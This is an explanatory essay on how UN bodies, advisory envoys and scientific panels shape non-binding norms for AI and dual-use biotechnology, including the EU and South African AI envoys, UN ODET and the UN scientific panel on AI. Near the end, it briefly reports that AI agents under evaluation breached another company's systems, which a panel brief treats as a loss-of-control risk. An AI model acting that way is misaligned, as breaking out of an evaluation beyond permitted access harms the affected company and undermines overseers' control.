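# How advisory envoys and UN bodies shape global norms for AI and dual-use biotechnology

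## Who gives the advice and what "non-binding" means

Envoys, scientific panels and United Nations (UN) bodies advise governments on how to handle artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology. Almost none of them can order a state or a company to do anything. Any influence they have comes mostly through norms, shared expectations about how states, companies or scientists should behave.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, entered into force in 1975, while most of the UN's institutions for AI date from 2025 and 2026. SpaceDaily reported that a UN technology office opened in January 2025 and that a scientific panel on AI had its 40 members by February 2026. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports more than 4,200 participants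 from nearly 170 states.

### The basic terms

A norm can exist without being written down. The oldest one in biology is that nobody should use disease as a weapon. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a SIPRI yearbook chapter by the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos, describes this norm as strong 50 years after the BWC took effect. The AI counterpart is newer and vaguer. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has repeatedly demanded that AI stay under human control.

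A standard is narrower. It is a specific written requirement or test that people can check conduct against. BWC members have agreed to exchange certain data by a standardised procedure, and the UN General Assembly has called on them to do so. It is possible to check whether a state has filed the data in that form. For AI, the US government announced an initiative in February 2026 to develop standards for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) describes the initiative as industry-led.

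A non-binding instrument, or soft law, is a text such as a recommendation, guideline or declaration that states expected conduct but creates no legal duty. An example in AI is the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024 and which led to the UN's scientific panel, according to Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy*. In biology, the declarations that members of the Biological Weapons Convention issue when they review the treaty serve a similar purpose.

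A mandate is the text that gives an envoy or body its task, powers, limits, reporting line and duration. General Assembly resolution 79/258 sets the mandate of the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (UN ODET). Its listed tasks are to advise, advocate, convene, coordinate and support, not to make rules. The mandate of the BWC's working group on strengthening the treaty is just as modest. The group must adopt its report by consensus, meaning that no participating state objects, and then hand it to a conference of all members "to decide on any further action" (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025).

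Dual-use biotechnology means biological knowledge, materials or tools that serve legitimate purposes but could also cause harm. A laboratory that learns how a virus enters human cells can use the knowledge to make a vaccine or a more infectious strain. An AI model that proposes proteins for a new drug might also propose a toxin. The BWC's central duty depends on this distinction between peaceful and harmful uses. According to NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, members may not hold biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The same agent can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on how much of it someone holds and why, which is a large part of why inspection is hard.

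### Which bodies can bind states

Under the Charter of the United Nations, the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, "may make recommendations" on almost any subject. The Security Council can also bind member states, because under Article 25 they all agree to accept and carry out its decisions.

| Source | Who appoints or takes part | Who decides | Legal force for states |
|---|---|---|---|
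| Advisory envoy | A government or an international organisation appoints one person | The envoy, within the mandate | None |
| Scientific panel | Governments or a UN organ, as the founding text provides | The experts, on findings only | None |
| UN secretariat office | The Secretary-General appoints staff; the Assembly can create the office | The Secretary-General, within what member states mandate and fund | None |
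| General Assembly resolution | All UN members | A majority of those voting, or two-thirds on important questions such as peace and security | A recommendation, though binding inside the UN on matters such as its budget |
| Security Council decision | Five permanent members, and ten that the Assembly elects for two years | Nine of fifteen votes; on matters of substance, any permanent member can veto | Binding on all UN members |
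| Meeting of treaty members | Each state party, meaning each state that has joined the treaty, sends a delegation | The members, in the BWC by consensus | Usually no new duty, but a guide to what existing duties mean |

The bottom three rows need some qualification, because not every Council text is binding. On the strict reading in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Soft law*, only resolutions under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers threats to the peace, are binding. The Council also seldom invokes Article 25 by name. A United Nations record of its practice lists four resolutions that did so between 1985 and 1999, three of which stressed Iraq's duty to comply. Biology does have a binding Council text, resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges all states to keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons away from non-state groups.

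The Assembly can do more than make recommendations. It approves the UN's budget, divides the cost among members and may create whatever subsidiary bodies it needs. It can therefore set up an office, a panel or an annual conference, and pay for the staff, through a resolution that no state has to obey at home.

Treaty meetings are the hardest to classify. A declaration by BWC members does not amend the BWC, and a new protocol would bind only the states that joined it, but members can say what the existing ban covers. A committee text from the BWC Seventh Review Conference (2011) reaffirmed that the ban in Article I applies to all relevant scientific and technological developments. On that reading, a biological weapon designed with an AI model falls under the ban written in the early 1970s, without a new treaty. The text also called the use of biological weapons "effectively a violation" of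 Article I, which lists acts from development to stockpiling but does not mention use.

### Why states choose texts that do not bind them

States routinely negotiate agreements and then declare them non-binding, which large private firms rarely do with a final agreement. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) offers four explanations. The simplest is coordination. Sometimes states only need to settle on the same rule, and once they have, none of them gains by departing from it.

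Another explanation for soft law is that a binding rule deters more violations but makes the remaining ones more damaging, because the violator loses more through retaliation and harm to its reputation. The other parties don't gain what the violator loses, so the parties are worse off as a group. Soft law is better for them when the extra expected loss from violations under a binding rule exceeds the benefit of deterring more violations.

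States may also choose a non-binding text because they doubt that today's rule will suit future conditions. Some of them can then depart from it and bring the others along without a formal renegotiation. This explanation seems to me to fit AI and biotechnology best, since a definition of a dangerous model or gene sequence can go out of date within a couple of years. The drawback, which Guzman and Meyer take into account, is that states can just as easily abandon such a text for selfish reasons as for good ones.

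The last explanation is that states set up courts and organisations whose non-binding interpretations of binding rules shape what everyone expects, including states that would never have agreed to those interpretations in a negotiation. The International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change is an example. According to IISD, an institute that reports on environmental negotiations, the court relied on the UN's climate science panel for the best available science and cited decisions by the Paris Agreement's members when it discussed the 1.5°C threshold. Neither the panel's advice nor the members' decisions were binding when issued, but the court used both in setting out states' obligations.

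The jurist Prosper Weil, whom Guzman and Meyer quote, held that non-binding obligations are "simply not law at all". He may be right about how to classify them, but they could still change conduct. In 1982 the Reagan administration declined to seek ratification of SALT II, a US–Soviet treaty on nuclear arms, but announced that the United States would keep to its terms as long as the Soviet Union did. Both sides followed the rules for several years. The case is less encouraging for AI and biotechnology, because satellites let each side count many of the other's missiles, and rivals have no comparable view into a laboratory or a computer model.

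Being binding is only one of the things that make a rule strong. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, distinguish obligation, precision and delegation, the last meaning that a third party has authority to apply the rule. A rule can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another. The BWC imposes a firm obligation but delegates almost nothing, since no body checks compliance. A guideline for companies that sell DNA could impose no obligation and still be precise enough for an auditor to use.

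### Why AI and biotechnology appear together

AI models now help researchers design proteins and even whole genomes, so advice on one field soon involves the other. In the SIPRI chapter, Lentzos writes that AI, synthetic biology and laboratory automation are together making the life sciences larger in scale, faster and more accessible, for good and ill. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) includes AI-enabled risks among those that any strengthening of the treaty must cover.

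Both fields also move faster than diplomacy. Talks on a protocol to verify the BWC broke down in 2001, and members agreed to restart work only in December 2022 (Philippine Mission in Geneva, *States agree to restart talks on enhancing bioweapons ban*). Three years later, a procedural deadlock kept the resulting working group from adopting a substantive final report. As the Geneva Dialogue opened, Guterres warned that AI was advancing faster than governments could measure or regulate it (Stanciuc, 2026, *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules*).

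The two fields start from very different places, however. A treaty with 190 states parties bans biological weapons. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Guterres named three gaps in a message to the working group on 7 December 2026: no permanent body to assess new science, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, but a permanent member may block action there.

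AI has no global treaty of its own. Until the Dialogue, states mostly worked through national and regional initiatives or smaller clubs such as the G7 and the OECD. They also disagree on the underlying norm. The EJIL: Talk! piece compared governments' statements at Geneva and found no reference to human rights in the statement from the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay, by contrast, wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. An adviser on AI therefore often has to find out first whether there is a norm that most governments would sign, whereas an adviser on biology can usually take the norm as given and work on ways to check compliance.

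### Six routes to influence

Without legal force, advice can still act by six routes, and a single report may travel by several of them.

The first is shared evidence. Governments that disagree about policy can still argue from the same facts if they trust the people who gathered them. The UN panel found in its first report that AI safeguards were lagging behind the technology's capabilities, and Guterres cited that finding at a summit in Barbados in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

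Advisers can also set an agenda. The Global Dialogue will reconvene in New York in May 2027, so governments need a position by then. Similarly, the BWC text in ICRC's *Biological Weapons Convention* requires reviews of the treaty to take new science into account, which gives diplomats a standing reason to consider scientific advice.

Non-binding advice also gives governments text to copy. An official drafting a law in a small ministry would often rather adapt a definition than invent one, and for this use a text's precision matters more than its rank. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law attributes the lack of legal obligations in many resolutions to the vague wording that organisations use to reach consensus, and adds that precise recommendations can have an impact without being binding. When Guterres called in Barbados for common terminology and comparable evaluations of AI systems,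 he was in effect requesting text of this kind. In biology, a list of sequences that DNA suppliers should look out for would serve the same purpose.

A fourth route is to let states compare one another's conduct. When BWC members exchange data in a common format, each can see what the others have left out. The Geneva Dialogue lets governments compare regulatory approaches, though speeches are a much weaker basis for comparison than completed forms.

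Some advice works by building capacity, because a state cannot apply a recommendation without staff to carry it out. A UN-supported network for AI has 27 centres of excellence across five regions, and Guterres has proposed a global fund. Money is the weak point. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that Zambia abstained on an AI draft in a General Assembly committee in November 2026 because nobody had secured the resources for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue.

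Finally, advice can help prepare later binding rules. The BWC working group's discussions could lead to negotiations on a legally binding protocol with compliance mechanisms. This is probably the slowest of the six routes, because the same idea was not pursued for about twenty years.

### Three attitudes to the advice

Supporters hold that advice builds norms. Hickok and colleagues, who work at an AI policy centre, describe the UN as a leading force in responding to AI. Guterres appeals to fairness as well as safety. He argues that countries exposed to the technology differ in their ability to manage it, so they need a shared understanding of the risks and a voice in decisions, even if their national rules differ.

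E-International Relations' *Why Have Resolutions of the UN General Assembly* records the familiar criticism that the Assembly is a "talking shop" whose decisions reflect the lowest common denominator. The EJIL: Talk! post is less sceptical. It finds little in the Geneva statements about a forum to keep AI from endangering peace or security, but suggests that states might commit themselves to universal access to the technology.

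Governments behave as if the wording of non-binding texts matters. The draft on which Zambia abstained passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, though it bound no state. However, Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. A dispute over wording is evidence that diplomats care about the text, but only weak evidence that anyone outside the negotiations will act on it.

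Opponents object to the steering itself. Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He warned countries against international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". These two complaints need separate evidence, since a purely symbolic body doesn't reduce a country's self-determination.

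The US position is also narrower in practice than the slogan. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that a State Department official opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on real-world harms. At the General Assembly in 2025, the United States invited countries to join a US-led initiative to use AI to help monitor and enforce the BWC. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who leads and on which subject.

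Supporters and sceptics disagree about uptake, meaning whether advice later appears in a decision, law, budget, company policy or practice. Researchers can look for evidence of this. Opponents may accept that evidence and become more worried, because they want to prevent UN texts from reshaping national law.

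## Defining an envoy's mandate

An advisory envoy can only represent, convene and advise, so what the envoy achieves depends heavily on who backs the role, how many staff it has, how long it lasts and what the envoy may say in public. Governments sometimes settle these terms late. In May 2026, a week before the European Union appointed its first envoy for industrial AI, Euronews (2026) reported that even inside the European Commission, the EU's executive, it was unclear what the job would involve. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had suggested the idea at a meeting with the heads of large European companies.

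### Who appoints the envoy, and for what

A president or secretary-general can appoint an envoy within days, and officials will return the envoy's calls because they know who appointed the envoy. An assembly of states needs months and will bargain over every post, but a later leader can't quietly drop a post it has created. A single ministry can also appoint an envoy, which connects the envoy to people who know the subject, but other ministries can ignore the advice.

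South Africa's special envoy for technology and AI is close to this last case. According to ITWeb's *SA appoints special envoy for AI and tech* (2026), the Department of Women, Youth and Persons with Disabilities announced in July 2026 that the government had appointed Lady Mariéme Jamme, who founded a movement that teaches girls to code. Her brief includes digital inclusion, which fits the department's work, and "responsible AI governance", which fits less obviously because most rules on AI would have to come from elsewhere in government.

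A broad scope lets an envoy follow a subject as it changes, while a narrow one makes it possible to judge whether the envoy has done the job and makes clear to other agencies where their own responsibilities begin. The EU post is broader than it looks. The European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* describes a scope that runs from data centres, supercomputers and chip supply chains to language models, cloud services and the use of AI across industry. Snabe, a Danish businessman, is also to advise on how innovation fits with EU law.

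An envoy's tasks can conflict, because a representative has to defend the employer's position while an adviser has to be able to say it is wrong. Euronews reported in May that the EU envoy was expected to do some of both, travelling to Silicon Valley as well as pushing industrial policy at home. The Commission's announcement in June listed only advice and a report as the envoy's tasks.

Naming a report as the product is useful because anyone can see whether it has arrived. B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026) reports that Snabe had planned a traditional report for March 2027 but handed over a "blueprint" on 30 November 2026, because AI was moving too fast to wait. Its main recommendations are to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from under 5% to 15% by 2030, build up a European chip design house, and develop European models for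 research and cybersecurity. The News International's *EU unveils 'industrial AI blueprint' to lead global race* (2026) describes the document as non-binding and agenda-setting.

### Reporting line, money and time

An envoy who reports to the head of an institution gets attention, but depends on that person's availability and time in office. Reporting to a department is slower but brings the advice closer to the officials who would draft the law. The Commission chose to do both, so Snabe advises von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president responsible for technology.

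An unpaid outsider costs almost nothing and can bring knowledge the institution lacks, which was the Commission's stated reason for choosing Snabe. But such a person needs other income and usually arrives without a team. Donations can fund an office quickly, but donors may leave or favour the projects they like. A regular budget is steadier but requires annual bargaining with everyone who pays into it.

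A short term focuses an envoy's work and prevents the appointment from outlasting its subject, but it suits writing a report better than diplomacy. Snabe's term ends on 31 March 2027, about ten months after it began and well before the 2030 target in his blueprint. Someone else will have to argue for the computing capacity in the budget rounds between then and 2030. A mandate could easily address this by naming the official who takes over the recommendations and must answer them.

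### Information, speech and outside interests

An envoy who sees draft laws and confidential company data can comment while positions can still change. The same access is a risk when the envoy also has a business career, because the envoy cannot unlearn a competitor's plans. One compromise is to grant access subject by subject and keep a record of it.

Freedom to speak publicly raises a similar problem. If the envoy may publish without permission, the government can't bury unwelcome advice, but its officials may share less with someone who could contradict them during a negotiation. In practice, envoys often speak publicly. Snabe told reporters in Brussels about his conclusions on the day he delivered them, including that Europe was "far behind" the United States and China in developing AI. Though blunt about Europe, the remark didn't criticise the people who had appointed him, so it shows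 little about how free he would have been to do that.

The dispute over Snabe has been mostly about his outside interests. He chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, the German industrial group. The Commission wrote that it had assessed his activities before appointing him to ensure no conflict of interest. It also wrote that he would suspend his seats on the board of C3.ai, a US software company, and on Google Cloud's advisory board. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026), the Commission also put safeguards in place in case he returns to industry.

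Critics were not satisfied. Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026) reports that 41 centre-left members of the European Parliament raised concerns. They asked, among other things, whether the Commission would publish the mandate and the selection procedure. Four campaign groups called for the Commission to revoke the appointment. The Good Lobby's *The 1st EU's AI envoy has a conflict of interest* (2026) sets out their reasons:

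- Siemens spends at least €3.5 million a year on lobbying in Brussels and has lobbied to narrow the EU's AI Act.
- Snabe still holds C3.ai shares worth more than $4 million.
- He sits on the board of Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power to data centres.
- He also sits on the board of Temasek, an investment fund with stakes in Nvidia, Amazon and Alibaba.

The Commission's announcement does not mention Bloom Energy or Temasek. The point about shares seems the hardest to answer, because suspending a board seat does not change the owner's financial interest.

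The blueprint then recommended that Europe roughly triple its share of computing capacity, which would mean more data centres and more demand for power. People with no shares in the industry recommend the same thing, so this isn't evidence of bias. But a reader who distrusts the advice can't rule bias out, and that alone makes the advice less valuable. Publishing a full declaration of interests would have taken little effort. Requiring Snabe to sell his shares would have been a stronger protection, but it might have deterred nearly every candidate with his experience from taking on ten months of unpaid work.

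Finally, a mandate can state what the envoy may not do. Existing agencies tend to treat a newcomer as a rival, and a written limit reassures them. If the list grows too long, the envoy can't respond to anything new. South Africa set its limit in one word by calling the post "non-executive".

### How the UN post became an office

Guterres announced in 2018 that he intended to appoint an envoy on technology. In June 2019 his advisory High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation listed what the envoy might do. *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*, from the UN office of that name, quotes the list. The envoy could identify emerging problems, coordinate governments and companies with a light touch, reinforce norms developed in other forums, and work with states, civil society and businesses "to support compliance with agreed norms". Other possible roles were to coordinate the UN's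 own agencies, advise the Secretary-General and promote shared digital resources.

Guterres's 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation kept less of this. The envoy would advise the UN's leaders on trends in technology, act as an advocate, and be a "first port of call" for governments, companies and civil society. The Roadmap dropped support for compliance, the task most likely to bring the envoy into conflict with a particular state or company. An official who relies on the goodwill of both would have found it hard to perform.

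Guterres appointed the first envoy in 2021 and Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat, in June 2022. Gill had run the panel's secretariat in 2018 and 2019, so he had helped produce the description of his later job. Donations funded the envoy's office. The United Nations' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), a report by the General Assembly's advisory committee on budgets, puts them at $5.27 million from January 2021 to November 2024. The European Union gave $1.79 million and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US charity, gave $1.5 million, together more than 60% of the total. At the end of November 2024 the office had eleven positions, of which two were vacant and three were held by junior professional officers.

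The change came through the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, in which member states asked for a proposal for a permanent office. Guterres proposed 16 posts at a cost of $2.69 million for 2025. Six already existed, funded by donations, and would move to the UN's regular budget. The other ten would be new. The advisory committee supported the six existing posts but recommended against the new ones for the time being. CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established* reports that the Assembly's budget committee followed this advice.

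The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/258, a budget resolution titled *Special subjects relating to the proposed programme budget for 2025* (2024), without a vote on 24 December 2024. The new Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) replaced the envoy's office on 1 January 2025. According to IISD, the Assembly granted $2.9 million of the $8.5 million that Guterres had requested for the whole Pact for the Future, the wider agreement that includes the Compact. ODET's share must have been well below the $2.69 million in his proposal, since ten of the sixteen posts had been dropped.

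### What the member states' backing changed

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (2025) announced a "strengthened mandate". Gill kept his three earlier tasks of advice, advocacy and convening, and gained the tasks of coordinating work on technology across the UN system and supporting the follow-up to the Compact. The bigger change is that all member states now pay for the core posts, including Gill's own, and only the Assembly can abolish them. Before 2025, a Secretary-General could have closed the envoy's office alone, and two large donors could have crippled it by withdrawing their funding.

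Member states also gained control over the office's size. The advisory committee wanted the Assembly to reassess the office's structure and needs in the next budget. Regular budget funding can still be cut. IISD's *UN revises 2026 programme budget estimates, responds to UN80 Initiative* reports proposed cuts for 2026 of 15.1% in resources and 18.8% in posts across the regular budget. If the cut in posts were spread evenly, an office with six posts would lose about one.

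The new backing did not give Gill authority over anyone else in the UN. UN officials assured the advisory committee that the office would practise "horizontal facilitation and not hierarchical oversight". They had reason to be careful, because a dozen UN bodies already worked on digital cooperation, including the telecommunications agency ITU, the culture and science agency UNESCO and the World Health Organization. More than 40 UN entities took part in a 2021 survey that Gill's predecessors in the envoy's office helped to conduct, which drew over 500 submissions on digital activities. Five groups already existed to coordinate parts of this work, the newest being a working group on AI with a secretariat from ITU and UNESCO.

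The officials who wanted to add a sixth coordinator argued that none of the other five had a mandate across all sectors and that small delegations needed one place to ask questions. Both arguments are plausible. A diplomat from a mission of four people can't follow a dozen agencies. But the advisory committee doubted that anyone had mapped the existing arrangements well enough, and it asked for a comprehensive mapping before the office grew. Overlap usually shows up as two bodies inviting the same officials to discuss the same question. A mandate can reduce it by naming which existing body leads on each subject, but ODET's mandate leaves that to cooperation.

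### Whether the UN mandate covers biotechnology

ODET's published tasks do not mention biotechnology. It describes its advice as covering "artificial intelligence, quantum technologies, and emerging technologies", and the last term could include almost anything. The advisory committee asked for a definition of the term and learned that the UN has no single one. Guterres's 2018 strategy, which led to the envoy's post, did list biotechnology, alongside AI, robotics, material sciences and social networking. During consultations in 2024, member states asked for a flexible name and mandate so that the office could take up new issues. A future head of ODET could therefore work on biotechnology without a new resolution.

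The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies has so far shown little sign of working on biotechnology. No item in its *News and Resources* between early 2024 and July 2026 deals with the subject. The activities listed there concern AI, open-source software and digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as those for identity and payments. The office supported the AI panel, opened a laboratory for AI governance in Valencia in May 2026 and agreed to work with the African Telecommunications Union.

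The US put AI and biotechnology in a single envoy's brief in January 2023, when the State Department opened an Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology. Its announced subjects also included quantum technology. The brief covered technology diplomacy in general, so biosecurity could be only a part of it. A joint brief specifically on AI and biosecurity would suit problems such as AI models that design proteins, where advice from only one field is incomplete. But few people know both fields well, and an AI envoy has no standing in the meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention's members. Two advisers, one in each field, with a written duty to consult each other may work about as well and would be easier to recruit.

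### Three sets of published terms

The table compares the published terms of the EU and South African envoys with those of the UN post. "Not stated" means that the published terms omit the matter, though an unpublished contract or general staff rules may cover it.

| Element | EU envoy for industrial AI | South African envoy for technology and AI | UN envoy and ODET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing authority | European Commission | The government, through a department's announcement | Secretary-General; the General Assembly created the office |
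| Scope | Industrial AI, from chips to applications | Technology diplomacy, responsible AI governance, digital inclusion | Digital and emerging technologies |
| Tasks | Advise, deliver a report | Represent the country, advise, build partnerships | Advise, advocate, convene, coordinate, support the Compact |
| Reporting line | President and one executive vice-president | Not stated | Secretary-General |
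| Staff and money | Unpaid; staff not stated | Honorary; staff and budget not stated | Six regular-budget posts at the start; donations possible |
| Duration | Until 31 March 2027 | Not stated | No end date stated |
| Access to information | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Freedom to speak publicly | Not stated | Not stated | Advocacy is a task; limits not stated |
| Outside interests | Two board roles suspended | Not stated | Not stated |
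| What the envoy may not do | Not stated | Executive work | Supervise other UN bodies |

South Africa's terms leave the most undefined. An honorary envoy without staff can usefully introduce investors to ministers or give a country a recognisable face at summits, but she can't easily comment on a forty-paragraph draft overnight or sit through every round of a negotiation. ITWeb describes Jamme as chief executive of her movement, which operates in nearly 90 countries. If she drew on its people for help, her two roles would be harder to tell apart, and the published terms contain no rule for that. She had held the post for only five months by December 2026, so it is too early to judge her work. Judging it later would also be difficult, because the terms specify no product or date.

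The lack of a provision on access to information matters in all three cases. An envoy without a budget can borrow staff, but can hardly ask for a draft law without knowing that it exists. One sentence in the mandate would be enough to fix this, for instance one giving the envoy the right to see proposals within the mandate's scope at the same time as the departments that must comment on them.

### The change of Secretary-General

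Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and the next one begins the following day. Hickok and colleagues credit much of the UN's work on AI to his leadership, which raises the question of how much of that work can continue without him. On 4 December, ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported that the Security Council had failed to agree on a successor after ten secret straw polls. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 of the 15 members in favour, but two of the four against her were permanent members with a veto. Some diplomats speculated that an under-secretary-general might act as caretaker. Massoud notes in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?* (2026) that the UN Charter has no rule for this situation.

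Some of what Guterres leaves behind rests on General Assembly decisions, including ODET and the scientific panel on AI, whose members the Assembly appointed for three years. These should continue under a new Secretary-General or a caretaker without further action. His more personal initiatives are less secure. In Geneva in July 2026, he announced a child safety pledge, an initiative on AI's environmental transparency and a proposed $3 billion Global Fund for AI. A fund like this needs someone senior to keep asking for money, which a caretaker is badly placed to do.

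Gill's position lies between the two. The regular budget pays for his post, but the Secretary-General chooses who fills it. A later Secretary-General could leave the post vacant for months or appoint someone and rarely meet with them. The office would then still formally exist but have no real advisory role. An envoy's influence therefore depends partly on whether the Secretary-General wants the advice, which no resolution can guarantee.

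A second test follows in 2027, when member states review the Compact. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, argues that the UN's instruments for AI, data and connectivity "share a secretariat, but little else", and that the review should give them a common purpose. He heads digital work at a UN University research centre, so he is arguing partly for his own organisation's field, but his point about procedure holds regardless. Two co-facilitators appointed by the president of the General Assembly will run the review, and they may settle its scope before a new Secretary-General has had time to form a view. A narrow review would check progress on the Compact's own paragraphs, most of which ODET already tracks. A wider one would also examine the arrangements that states have built outside the UN, which would give ODET more work and a greater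 risk of offending governments.

If Guterres had left at the end of 2023, his successor could have ended the envoy's work by not appointing anyone and letting the donor agreements expire. In 2027, ending it would take either a public budget vote or prolonged neglect. Neglect is harder to see, but it would show in how long the new Secretary-General takes to confirm or replace Gill, whether the head of ODET keeps the rank of under-secretary-general and direct access to the Secretary-General, and how many of the six posts are filled at the end of the year.

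## Setting up a scientific panel that governments will trust

Unlike an envoy, who needs the confidence of whoever made the appointment, a scientific panel needs the confidence of researchers and of governments that distrust one another. Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that the science loses credibility if governments are too involved, but that policymakers may find the results irrelevant if governments have no part in it.

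The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the latest attempt to get this balance right. The General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025, after an advisory body convened by Guterres proposed it. Its members assess existing research and do not run their own experiments.

### The terms of resolution 79/325

The panel's mandate is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325. Its main terms are these:

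- The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in their personal capacity.
- The Secretary-General holds an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 names, and the Assembly appoints them.
- No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.
- Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.
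- The panel elects two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country.
- It produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, which it presents to the Global Dialogue, and thematic briefs when it sees a need.
- Its work covers only non-military AI.

The two-step appointment gives states a say without letting each of them fill a seat. States could put forward candidates, but the Secretary-General only had to give their nominations "due consideration". According to Oweke, developing countries had wanted more influence over nominations and a limited way for governments to guide the panel's administration. Richer countries opposed giving governments any such role in the administration.

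More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for every seat. Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that ITU, UNESCO and Gill's office, ODET, reviewed the candidates.

Choosing members for regional balance leaves a panel with less expertise, though it is hard to say how much less. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists members of 37 nationalities, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Four of the 40 members are thus from China or the United States, whose institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models that the report counts for 2025. A panel in proportion to those figures would consist almost entirely of Americans and Chinese, and most governments would have little reason to trust it. However, a regionally balanced panel probably has fewer members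 with first-hand experience of training frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

Members' nationalities are also a poor guide to where they work. Oweke counts four members who work mainly for large US technology firms. Only two members are listed as US nationals, so at least two of those four count towards another country's share.

"Personal capacity" means that members do not speak for their governments. Each has promised not to accept instructions from a government or any other outside source. One practical advantage of this rule is that two Americans sit on the panel even though their government voted against it. But the promise does not address influence that comes through a salary or a research grant.

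### Why the panel leaves out military AI

The military exclusion grew stronger as the negotiations went on. In an early draft from June (UN, 2025), the words "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact. In the next draft, the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI. By 17 July, the text limited "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to the non-military domain, and the Assembly kept that wording.

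An exclusion of this kind makes a panel easier to accept for states that don't want outsiders examining their weapons programmes. But the same AI model can write software for a hospital or an army, so the panel has to decide where its remit stops. In its preliminary report, the panel interprets the exclusion broadly, treating the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate to the extent that it concerns the military domain. The panel can therefore consider a terrorist group's use of a chatbot to make a pathogen, but not a state laboratory's use of one to do the same for an army. The science mechanism that members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been planning could cover the state laboratory, if they ever agree on it.

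### How often to report, and who pays

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that each working group publish a semi-annual report and an update six months later, with extra reports on urgent topics. The Assembly later chose a slower schedule of one annual report and left the rest to the panel's discretion.

The panel used that discretion within three months of its first report. On 21 September 2026 it released a brief on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains that the brief was issued as an "advance unedited version" so that world leaders could have it during their week in New York. Oweke had pointed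 out in June that thematic briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Less scrutiny may be acceptable for an account of a single incident, but governments are likely to treat the briefs the same way as the reports.

The Assembly gave the panel no new money. In Resolution 79/325, it asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and encouraged donations, which must be made public. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, contributed money or services to the first report. In June 2026, one of the co-chairs asked states at an Assembly briefing to pay for more in-person meetings.

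Oweke writes that member states were unwilling to give the panel's secretariat to ODET and wanted to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. Gill and ODET now coordinate it anyway, with people from ITU, UNESCO and other agencies. The panel's independence does have some protection. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* states that the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings, and the three UN University staff who help with editing and drafting answer to the panel on substance.

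### The vote on the 40 members

The UN General Assembly had adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The first recorded opposition came half a year later, when the United States asked for a vote on the appointments. The Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members didn't vote.

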